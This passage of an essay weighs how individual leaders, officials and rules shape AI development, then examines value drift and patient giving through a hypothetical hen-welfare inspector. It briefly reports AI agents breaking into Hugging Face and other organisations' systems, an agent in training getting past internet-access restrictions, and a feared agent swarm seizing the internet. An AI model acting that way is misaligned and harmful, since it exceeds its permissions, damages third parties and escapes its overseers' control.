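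So investors will apparently tolerate a six-week delay, at least while new products keep appearing, but nobody has tested whether they would tolerate a year. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns, which may give Amodei somewhat more room than the head of an ordinary listed company. Cheng reported in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) that Sam Altman was putting off OpenAI's own share offering. A leader who delays an offering keeps some freedom from shareholders but goes without money that his rivals have.

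In the United States, antitrust law may prevent two leaders of competing AI companies from agreeing to slow down, even if both want to. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that an existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

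Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspects that big companies want regulation and an antitrust exemption together to keep out smaller ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Ferguson's predecessor Lina Khan thinks existing laws are enough to deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered a meeting to any frontier company with a concern.

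The officials and the companies may be talking about different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies said that firms sharing technical details of cyber threats were unlikely to get into trouble. An AI company could probably also warn its rivals that one of its models had learned to escape a test. But Mondaq's guide points out that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether such an agreement needed special protection.

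A private lawsuit may provide an answer before the agencies do. On 18 September a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged pact to slow development. According to *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis Hetzscholdt credits to ChatGPT, the main weakness of the case is the difficulty of showing that customers have already been harmed. Even a weak case can lead a cautious lawyer to advise a chief executive not to take a rival's call.

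Competition law allows a company to slow down on its own, and it doesn't stop a legislature from requiring every company to slow down. A company leader who wants a joint slowdown therefore has good reason to ask for a law, but whether it passes depends on people outside her company.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board that can dismiss the chief executive seems to hold the most power in a company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors governed a non-profit that controlled the business, and no shareholder could outvote them. Their duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity, not to investors.

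Altman's dismissal from OpenAI lasted less than a week. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. Nearly all the staff threatened to go. Many of them also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put the sale at risk. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

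It's not clear that safety was the issue, though people often tell this as a story about money defeating safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that finding, since it kept Altman on. Still, the crisis tested whether the directors could remove a leader, but gives only indirect evidence about whether they could have slowed his work.

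A written rule allowed OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, and four of its six directors voted to do so. If Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had voted the other way, the board would have split evenly, so he had an unusually clear chance to influence the outcome. But the power to dismiss Altman didn't ensure that the company would keep working afterwards, and within three days Sutskever had said he regretted his part and signed the staff's letter demanding Altman's return.

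If OpenAI's directors had prepared the staff, given fuller reasons for dismissing Sam Altman or lined up a successor whom Microsoft would accept, the dismissal might have lasted. Someone who hopes to influence the outcome of transformative AI should therefore be wary of any post that comes with a dramatic power and few allies. A ministry official who banned a type of barn overnight, against the wishes of her minister, the farmers and her own department, might see the ban reversed within days, as Altman's dismissal was.

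### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it has described as the first of its kind. The company promised to pause developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

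The new condition is much like the wide lead in the example above. A company far ahead can wait without falling behind, but one that is level with its rivals may decide that waiting would only put somebody else in front. Amodei ran Anthropic when it made the promise and when it withdrew it, so a change of leader can't explain the withdrawal. Competition is the most likely explanation, though he may also have changed his mind about what pauses achieve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

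The promise was weak because the company that made it could also rewrite it. Anyone inside Anthropic who argued for the original wording in 2023 won a policy change that lasted about two and a half years. In terms of the five factors, the counterfactual change may have been large, but only a small share of it lasted. The promise also disappeared just as AI was starting to improve faster, when its supporters would most have wanted it.

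Anthropic kept some restraint when it gave up the promise. Tech Trenches notes that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei later thought this had probably lost it much of a several-month lead. Delaying a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development, since the company can still use the model itself. But the delay shows that leaders sometimes accept a commercial loss that no written rule obviously required.

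### Refusing the Pentagon

Governments can press a company to do what its leaders have refused to do. In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions against using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the technology for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the restrictions. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a "supply chain risk", which obliged military contractors to cut their commercial ties with it. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the government had historically reserved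 that label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic brought two lawsuits over its designation as a supply chain risk, and the courts have disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it. She pointed out that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to compel it to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a separate rule. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the definition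 of a supply chain risk depended on what the company did, not why.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the rest of the federal government can still use it. Anthropic said after the appeal ruling that it was considering further review.

Amodei's refusal is some of the best evidence that a leader can choose differently from his rivals under the same pressure. OpenAI signed with the same customer that week. Amodei had his staff's support and could point to Anthropic's existing written limits, but he could have abandoned those limits, as the company had just abandoned its promise to pause. Under a different leader, the company might well have given in.

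It is much less certain that the refusal changed what the military did with AI. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours. It also kept using Claude for a while, including in its bombing campaign in Iran, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* noted in March. The refusal may have mattered more through the courts. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but held that it may not punish a supplier for publicly criticising the government. If that ruling stands, the next company that objects will take a smaller risk.

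The case also complicates any plan to rely on the state. By June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei wanted the government to have the power to stop dangerous models. An administration could also use that power against a company that refused to give in to it. How it used the power would depend on the wording of the law, the courts and, to some extent, who was defence secretary.

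### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in the summer of 2026, which shows that competition does not fully determine what companies do. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing well at tasks. It announced on 18 August that this pause had lasted two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access.

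Incidents seem to have caused these pauses. Each company paused soon after an incident and mainly stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong. No law required them to stop. The leaders had to make the decision, but they had been in charge for years and had not stopped similar work until the evidence changed.

In the example, if a break-in convinces both leaders that each fast company adds 35 percentage points to the risk of disaster instead of 25, each leader loses 42 from the added risk by going fast and gains only 40 in the market. Both then slow down without any agreement. When engineers fix the fault, or the fright wears off, the leaders lower their estimate again and have less reason to wait.

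A pause after an incident can still set a company back against its rivals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause had "a real competitive cost", although OpenAI had just had two embarrassing failures and had reason to stress how much it gave up in response. They also complain of having to make such decisions without knowing what standards their rivals apply, which is the problem verification is meant to solve.

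Waiting for a scandal in an AI-run barn could work if the inspector has already drafted a rule when it comes, since ministers will be looking for something to adopt. But someone has to notice the suffering and describe it in a way that alarms people. Ministers may never hear about incidents that hurt only hens unless someone like her tells them.

### Amodei's essay and what came of it

On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step at once and said parts of the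 second would need government support.

His rivals Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

They did not all agree to the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Under his version, a company could still develop AI as fast as it liked in private. Trump, however, rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, and *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, accused the companies of forming a cartel.

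Amodei gave two reasons for writing, neither of them a change in his values: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by building a lasting network of hijacked computers. Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and more than a thousand employees across the industry had signed a letter about it in July. If Amodei had not written, another leader might well have made a similar appeal before the end of the year.

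Amodei probably affected its timing and form. A leader who fears being the only one to slow down benefits when her rivals say publicly that they share her worry, and somebody has to speak first. The clearest result was Altman's matching promise on evaluators, which he might not have made, or not in that form, if Amodei hadn't already made his. Evaluators could eventually provide the verification that a lasting deal would need.

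By December the slowdown was modest. Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay, and Zvi Mowshowitz's November round-up covers new releases by OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's six-week delay is the most definite later step. Amodei says no safety incident caused it, which makes it better evidence of a leader's own choice than the summer's pauses. But only Anthropic knew the original date, and smaller-scale research there has continued. An evaluator working inside the company might be able to confirm that the pause took place, though Tech Trenches objects that an outsider cannot.

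Anthropic has also adopted a rule to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to keep a model from building its own successor without human involvement. He would also let regulators block the training or release of models that lack adequate safeguards. Waiting 90 days could put a company behind its competitors unless they all had to wait too, which is probably why he can ask for a compulsory wait at least four times as long as Anthropic's own. In the same essay, he wrote that voluntary steps would not be enough and that only a law could secure wide compliance.

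### Rules as a way of using influence

Building rules is one form of personal influence, because somebody has to draft each rule, find a sponsor for it and defend it when it becomes inconvenient. Those people can be as hard to replace as a chief executive, though people who trust institutions sometimes speak as if good rules made individuals unimportant. The alternative to building rules is to depend on the right person being in the room when a decision is made.

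The example allows a rough comparison. A chief executive who goes slow, when her replacement would have gone fast, lowers the risk of disaster by 25 percentage points. A law that slows both companies lowers it by 50 points, so an official who raises the chance of that law from 10% to 11% lowers the risk by half a point on average, one fiftieth of the chief executive's effect. But a ministry has many officials and a frontier company has only one chief executive, so the inspector could easily be more than fifty times as likely to get the official's job as the chief executive's.

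Writing a rule also changes when a person needs to be present. An executive who relies on her own judgement must still be in office, and still hold her values, when the decision is made. Someone who writes a rule has to be there earlier, while legislators or managers are deciding what it should be, and the rule may then keep working without her. This makes it less important that she survives until transformative AI arrives, and makes her work in the next few years more important.

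How much the inspector gains from a rule depends on who can undo it. Anthropic could withdraw its promise whenever it chose. OpenAI's directors had written authority, but it failed once almost everyone they needed refused to cooperate. A statute is harder to remove because a legislature has to vote again. Farmers who have already paid for the larger barns it requires may also lobby to keep it, so that new competitors must pay too. The inspector would do best with a rule that powerful people will soon have their own reasons to defend.

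She would also have to accept that a rule strong enough to stop a careless successor will sometimes stop her, perhaps after she has learned more than she knew when she wrote it. If she drafts a clause in 2027 setting a minimum space for each hen, and learns in 2032 that hens suffer more from boredom than from crowding, her own clause may be the main obstacle to better barns.

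## Whether people keep their values long enough to act on them

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants. Because he knows that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and treat the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

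In middle age, the husband does ask his wife. Normally, whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that only the young man could release her, and that he is no longer there to do so. Her view makes more sense if, as Parfit believed, the ties between a person's earlier and later selves can weaken over time. But the husband could answer that he is the same man and has grown wiser.

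The inspector has signed no such document. If she spends ten years working her way up to a senior post, she is relying on her 45-year-old self to use it to help hens.

### Learning and drifting

The Russian's wife needs to know why he changed his mind. He might have seen peasants in the next district lose their new land to moneylenders within two years, which his younger self would have wanted to know, or he might just have got used to living in a large house.

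Marisa Jurczyk (2019) asked other effective altruists *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?* while researching value drift for her undergraduate thesis. A commenter, Larks, replied that the answer depends on what causes the drift. People may think hard about two conflicting values and decide which matters more, and their earlier selves would probably approve. But their values may also change because of a head injury, years of propaganda, or a half-conscious sense that another opinion would raise their status. Larks thinks careful thought is rarely the real cause, and that most people who credit it have given in to propaganda or the pursuit of status. This is a guess, but it is a reasonable warning for people whose new values suit their employer.

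One commenter on Toon Alfrink's *Against value drift* (2019) objected that people who fear value drift seem to fear learning that they were wrong. Another replied that they had become less angry about extreme inequality after seeing it so often in the San Francisco Bay Area, though no argument had persuaded them to care less. The inspector may be less prone to this kind of drift than most people, since she works in a slaughterhouse and still minds what happens to the birds.

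She can't leave the judgement entirely to her older self, who will probably describe any change as learning. But she could make a list now of what would change her mind. For example, she might decide to work on fish instead if good evidence showed that they suffer more than hens. If she finds at 45 that she has stopped working on animals, and nothing on the list has happened, she will have reason to be suspicious.

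### People who leave effective altruism

Much of the data on how long people keep acting on their ideals comes from effective altruism, whose members often worry about losing theirs. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey Savoie (2018) looked at 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, about five years earlier. All had belonged to it for at least six months and had acted on its ideas, such as by taking a job or pledging money. Sixteen had made it their main priority, which Savoie treated as equivalent to giving away half their income. Five years later, nine of them were still that committed. The other 22 had a commitment closer to giving 10%, and eight of them had kept it up.

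If people left at a steady rate, these figures would mean that the first group lost about 11% of its members each year and the second lost 18%. However, about three quarters of those who left the first group only dropped to the lower level. The samples are tiny, so even if Savoie had picked the 16 at random, the true share who stay could easily be anywhere from a third to three quarters. He picked people he knew well enough to keep track of, and he thought this made the results too optimistic because he tends to befriend the most dedicated. Most of the people he spoke to had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

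A commenter on Savoie's post gave a more encouraging example. Of the 17 people who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011, about three quarters still seemed highly dedicated six and a half years later. One of the 17 pointed out that they were all students and volunteers then, so they were less exceptional than "founding team" suggests. According to later comments, one of the 17 had since stopped identifying with the movement, and another had come back to work for the organisation. A single count after five years would miss anyone who left and later returned.

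Benjamin Todd later estimated the chance of dropping out within five years at 10% for people who are highly engaged and have friends in the movement, 20% for the 2,000 or so most engaged members, and 40% for people who have pledged to give but are otherwise uninvolved. *Retention in EA*, a series of forum posts, compares these estimates with figures of 14 to 26% for vegetarians, 54% for committed members of a Southern Baptist church's youth ministry, and 15 to 51% for people who signed up for Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. The ranges are wide, and giving up vegetarianism is a different kind of change from leaving a church youth group at 18, but the figures suggest that effective altruists are not unusually likely to drop out.

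More recent evidence on pledges is less encouraging. Giving What We Can asks people to promise 10% of their income to effective charities for the rest of their working lives. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people stop giving sooner than the organisation had thought. About 30% record a donation on its platform five years after pledging, though some of the others may give without recording it there. People who tried a temporary pledge first were much more likely to keep the full one. The trial may have prepared them, or people who would have given up may have decided after the trial not to take the full pledge.

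### Leaving without changing one's mind

All these figures measure what people do, and people can stop doing something they still care about. For *A Qualitative Analysis of Value Drift in EA* (2020), Jurczyk interviewed 18 effective altruists. Three felt they had drifted from the movement's values, and they blamed burnout, quarrels with other members or a move to a city without an active group. The one who had moved became involved again after moving back. Fifteen said that losing touch with the community might make them or others leave, and twelve mentioned competing commitments such as family. None of the 18 had left. Jurczyk had asked participants to refer her to people who had, but only two of the people they suggested agreed to an interview, and both were still heavily involved.

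West (2021) got round this problem in the first part of *Retention in EA* by asking roughly 20 people, mostly local group organisers, why others had left. The main reasons they gave were that people couldn't find a way to contribute, didn't fit in or fell out with someone, had a child or moved house, or burned out. Most of these are changes of circumstance. But an organiser may not know why someone stopped coming, and someone who has lost interest may find it easier to say she is busy.

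Alfrink goes further and argues that people's incentives drift while their values mostly do not. On this view, people always respond to rewards such as prestige and power, and they leave a movement when something else starts to reward them more. Commenters objected that people sometimes act with nothing to gain. Sophie Scholl distributed leaflets against the Nazis, who executed her for it, and Irena Sendler risked her life smuggling Jewish children out of the Warsaw ghetto. Someone replied that even they may have hoped for the approval of one or two people close to them. But if any possible approval counts as an incentive, the theory can explain anything a person does, so it predicts very little.

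A weaker version of the theory is more useful. Suppose the inspector's concern for hens fades in a ministry where nobody shares it. If it revives when she spends time with other campaigners, her surroundings were probably responsible, and she can protect it by choosing her friends and employer carefully. If it doesn't revive, her values have probably changed. If they are likely to change wherever she works, she has more reason to act early or commit herself in advance.

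People can also cause the value drift they expect in others. One commenter on Savoie's post had recently had a baby and found that fellow effective altruists assumed she no longer cared about making a difference. Nobody asked the child's father, also an effective altruist, whether he wanted to stay at home. She pointed out that people often share opportunities informally, so a mother may not hear about them if everyone thinks she has lost interest.

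A person's values may also seem to have drifted because everyone else's have changed. *The EA movement's values are drifting. You're allowed to stay* describes how the priorities at the centre of the movement have shifted over six years. If the inspector's friends switch from hen welfare to AI safety and she doesn't, a survey might count her as a dropout even though her priorities haven't changed.

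### How much adults change

Studies that follow people for decades suggest that broad values are fairly stable. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom came from wealthy conservative families. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, but only 15% of juniors and seniors did. The college had apparently changed their views. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) followed the women up to 1984, when most were around 70. On the whole they were still well to the left of comparable women. Many had married men and made friends who agreed with them, which probably helped their views last.

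A larger but much shorter study, *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016), followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years. People who cared more than others about something at the start mostly still did at the end.

These results are only partly reassuring for the inspector. A questionnaire might show that she still values kindness at 59, even if all her kindness now goes to her grandchildren. Political views also take little effort to keep, so voting the same way for fifty years shows less staying power than giving up weekends for that long.

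People tend to underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people expected less change than people ten years older remembered. Participants also said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years, but $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play next week. The inspector could make the same mistake by training for years for a post that she won't want when she is older.

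The study compares different people, and some may exaggerate how much they have changed. For personality, the researchers compared their results with a study that tested the same people about ten years apart, and found a similar amount of change. They had no such check for values. People who expect to change but don't know in which direction might also reasonably predict that they will be about the same as now. But the gap remained when the researchers simply asked people how much they expected to change overall. So the inspector's confidence that she will always care about hens is weak evidence that she will.

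### Employers and chatbots

Some employers change their staff's values, though people also choose employers who already suit them. *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Those who spent more time with mentors and at social events came to fit their firm's values better. Those whose values matched the firm's from the start were happier and more likely to stay.

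Later research suggests that choice often matters more. *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions* (Bardi and colleagues, 2014) followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain. All three groups had values that suited their new setting from early on. The migrants, whose lives had changed the most, showed the clearest signs of adapting their values. If the inspector joined her own country's agriculture ministry and kept her home and friends, her values might change little. Moving to another city to join a frontier AI company would be more like migrating, so it might change them more.

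She may also talk to AI systems every day, wherever she works. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with an AI system shifts people's priorities in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay put with a partner. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then answered questions about their own values. Before advising on the second, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary.

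Compared with the readers, the people who chatted shifted towards personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points, on a questionnaire with a six-point scale. They mainly gave more weight to goals such as success and power, and said they cared about others almost as much as before. By the third dilemma, which everyone did without AI, the difference between the groups had almost disappeared. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time may explain part of the effect.

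A shift that disappears within the hour won't turn an animal campaigner into a careerist. But if the inspector accepts a job offer while a chatbot is helping her weigh it up, she may have to live with the decision for years. The experiment can't show what happens to people who have such conversations every day. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier 30-minute exercise designed to change people's values, and researchers could still detect its effects four weeks later.

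### Age, survival and drift

The inspector can compare her chance of keeping her values with her chance of staying alive. Suppose that each year she has a 5% chance of ceasing to care enough about hens to act on it. The chance that she still cares after *t* years is then 0.95 to the power *t*:

*0.95⁴ = 81% in 2030, 0.95⁹ = 63% in 2035 and 0.95²⁴ = 29% in 2050*

The 5% is an assumption. It is close to the 4.4% a year implied by Todd's estimate for the most engaged 2,000 people, and less than half the rate Savoie found even in his more committed group. Both figures include people who left because their circumstances changed, so the rate for changed values alone is probably lower. If the inspector uses 5% to cover changed circumstances as well, subtracting for them again when she estimates her chance of being in position would count them twice.

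The United States Social Security Administration publishes life tables, which show what share of people would reach each age at current death rates. The table below uses them to give approximate figures for a woman of 35 and for the inspector's aunt, who is 80 and cares just as much about hens. The lower rows show the chances of keeping one's values at three rates of drift.

| | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
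|---|---|---|---|
| Alive, if 35 now | over 99% | 99% | 93% |
| Alive, if 80 now | 80% | 50% | under 1% |
| Same values, 1% drift a year | 96% | 91% | 79% |
| Same values, 5% drift a year | 81% | 63% | 29% |
| Same values, 10% drift a year | 66% | 39% | 8% |

At 5% drift, the inspector has a 27% chance of being both alive and still committed in 2050 (0.93 × 0.29). Removing every risk of dying before then would raise this only to 29%, while halving her rate of drift would raise it to about 51%. Even at 1% drift, she is more likely to lose her values by 2050 than to die. Spending an evening a week with people who care about hens might therefore help her plan more than spending it at the gym.

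Death and value drift are about equally likely to stop her aunt from acting by 2030, but by 2035 death is the bigger obstacle. The aunt has a 32% chance of being alive and still committed in 2035. That chance would be 50% if her values could not change and 63% if she could not die. She is 80 and has cared about animals all her life, so her yearly chance of losing that commitment may well be below 5%, which would make survival matter even more. She will almost certainly be dead by 2050.

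Value drift generally matters more than death until a person's yearly risk of dying exceeds her yearly risk of drifting. For American women, the risk of dying passes 1% a year at about 65, 5% in the early eighties and 10% in the late eighties. Men reach these levels several years sooner. So a woman in her seventies has more reason to worry about her health than her values if her yearly risk of drifting is 1%, but less if it is 5%.

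Assuming a constant rate of drift probably overstates how many people leave over long periods. Suppose that half of all committed people never leave, while each of the others has a 14% chance of leaving every year. After nine years, 63% would remain, the same share as if everyone had a 5% chance of leaving each year. But most of the people likely to leave would have gone by then, so 51% would remain after 24 years instead of 29%. Todd also expects people who have already stayed for years to leave more slowly. If the inspector has worked to help hens since she was 20, she is more likely to stay committed than someone who took up the cause last spring.

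### Acting now or preparing

Drift makes long preparation less attractive, but the date of transformative AI can matter more. Suppose the inspector can do one unit of good a year if she starts now, or train for eight years and then do two units a year. Over 24 years without drift, she would do 32 units if she trains and 24 if she starts now. With 5% drift a year, the expected totals are nearly the same, about 15 if she trains and 14 if she starts now. But if the important decisions have been made by 2035, she would have only one useful year after training, and the expected totals would be 1.3 if she trains and 7.4 if she starts now.

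Savoie recommends preparation that does some good along the way, such as gaining experience at a charity instead of a prestigious firm. He also suggests choosing skills that are hard to use for anything else, so that leaving is less tempting. A degree in development economics, for example, is less helpful for getting a job in banking than one in economics. The inspector might likewise study animal welfare science instead of management. But AI could change the work so much that narrow skills become useless, and she would then need the options she had given up.

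Darius Meissner gave the main argument for patience in his reply to Jurczyk's question. He argued that most effective altruists are young and will probably be most productive in their forties, so much of the good they could do is still ahead of them. For this reason, he would regard losing his motivation as a small moral tragedy. His argument is weaker for someone who expects the decisive years to come before she is 40.

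### Giving and patient philanthropy

The inspector can help hens by donating money, wherever she is. She could give it away this year, or invest it and give more later. At a 5% annual return, $1,000 grows to about $1,550 in nine years. But at 5% annual drift, she has a 63% chance of still wanting to give it away, so the expected gift is about $980. At 1% drift, it would be about $1,420. Whether to wait therefore depends heavily on the drift rate, which nobody knows well.

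She can reduce the risk by giving up control of her money. Savoie points out that money in a savings account may end up paying for a bigger house or a fancier wedding. If she puts it in a donor-advised fund, she can't take it back and can only recommend gifts from it to charities. This protects hens if she becomes selfish, but not if she becomes devoted to opera, since an opera house may also be a charity. A trust for hens alone would be safer against that kind of change but harder to adapt. Regular payments straight from her salary are a weaker safeguard because she can cancel them, but they continue until she does.

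In *Discounting for Patient Philanthropists*, the economist Philip Trammell makes the most systematic argument for waiting to give. He considers a donor who cares as much about people in the future as about people today. Most other donors and governments are less patient and spend sooner. The patient donor can let them fund present needs while she invests her money, then spend the larger sum on work they have left unfunded.

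In the simplest version of the model, where the donor acts alone, the best share of the fund to spend each year is

*r − (r − δ)/η*

Here *r* is the rate of return, and *δ* is the donor's discount rate, or how much less she values a benefit for each year she has to wait. *η* describes how quickly extra spending in the same year becomes less useful. If *η* is 1, the formula reduces to *δ*, so a donor with a discount rate of 1% should spend 1% of the fund each year, and one with a rate of 4% should spend 4%.

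Trammell treats value drift as an addition to the discount rate. If a fund has a yearly chance of falling into the hands of people with other aims, its founder should value its future spending less, just as she would if a government might seize the money. In the simplest case, a 5% rate of drift would raise the best share of the fund to spend each year from 1% to 6%. Drift is a reason to spend faster, but not necessarily to spend everything now. It also gives a donor a strong reason to set up a fund that will keep to its purpose better than she would.

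The arrival of AI could raise the rate further. If the inspector sees a 10% chance each year that people will lose all influence over the future of farming, the same reasoning would add ten percentage points, and she should spend about 16% a year. But AI may also raise returns on investment or reveal much better ways to help hens, and then money saved until the 2030s could be worth a great deal. Trammell's model can include these possibilities, but it doesn't provide their probabilities. The inspector could give some of her money to the campaign against cages now and put the rest in a fund that must spend it on animals.

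### Books, students and promises

Writing can influence people long after the writer has lost interest or died. In 1964 Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, an account of factory farming in Britain. The public reaction led the government to appoint a committee under the zoologist Roger Brambell, which reported in 1965 that farm animals should at least be able to stand up, lie down, turn round, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. The European Union's ban on the barest kind of battery cage came into force in 2012, twelve years after Harrison died. The book was not the only cause, since Harrison kept campaigning for most of her life and many others worked for the ban for decades. Very few books have this kind of success.

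Teaching spreads the risk among several people. Suppose she trains three younger colleagues, each of whom has the same 29% chance as she does of still caring in 2050. The chance that at least one of them will is

*1 − 0.71³, or about 64%*

This assumes that their values change independently. If all three work in the same office and go to the same parties, the same pressures may change them all at once, so she would do better to train people who will work in different places. Her aunt has even more to gain from training students, because they are likely to outlive her. But the students must also reach useful positions, and they may come to interpret the cause in ways their teacher would dislike.

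The Russian's promise has the opposite problem, because it leaves no room for learning. His wife must refuse to cancel the gift even if he has discovered that it would ruin the peasants. He could instead have asked her to consent only if he gave her a reason that would have convinced him at 25, and still held to it a year later. The inspector could make a similar arrangement with a friend who cares about hens, by putting some of her savings in a trust that neither of them can redirect alone. The friend would need to be able to tell whether the inspector had found a new argument or just wanted the money for something like a new kitchen. The friend's own values would also need to be unlikely to drift in the same direction at the same time.
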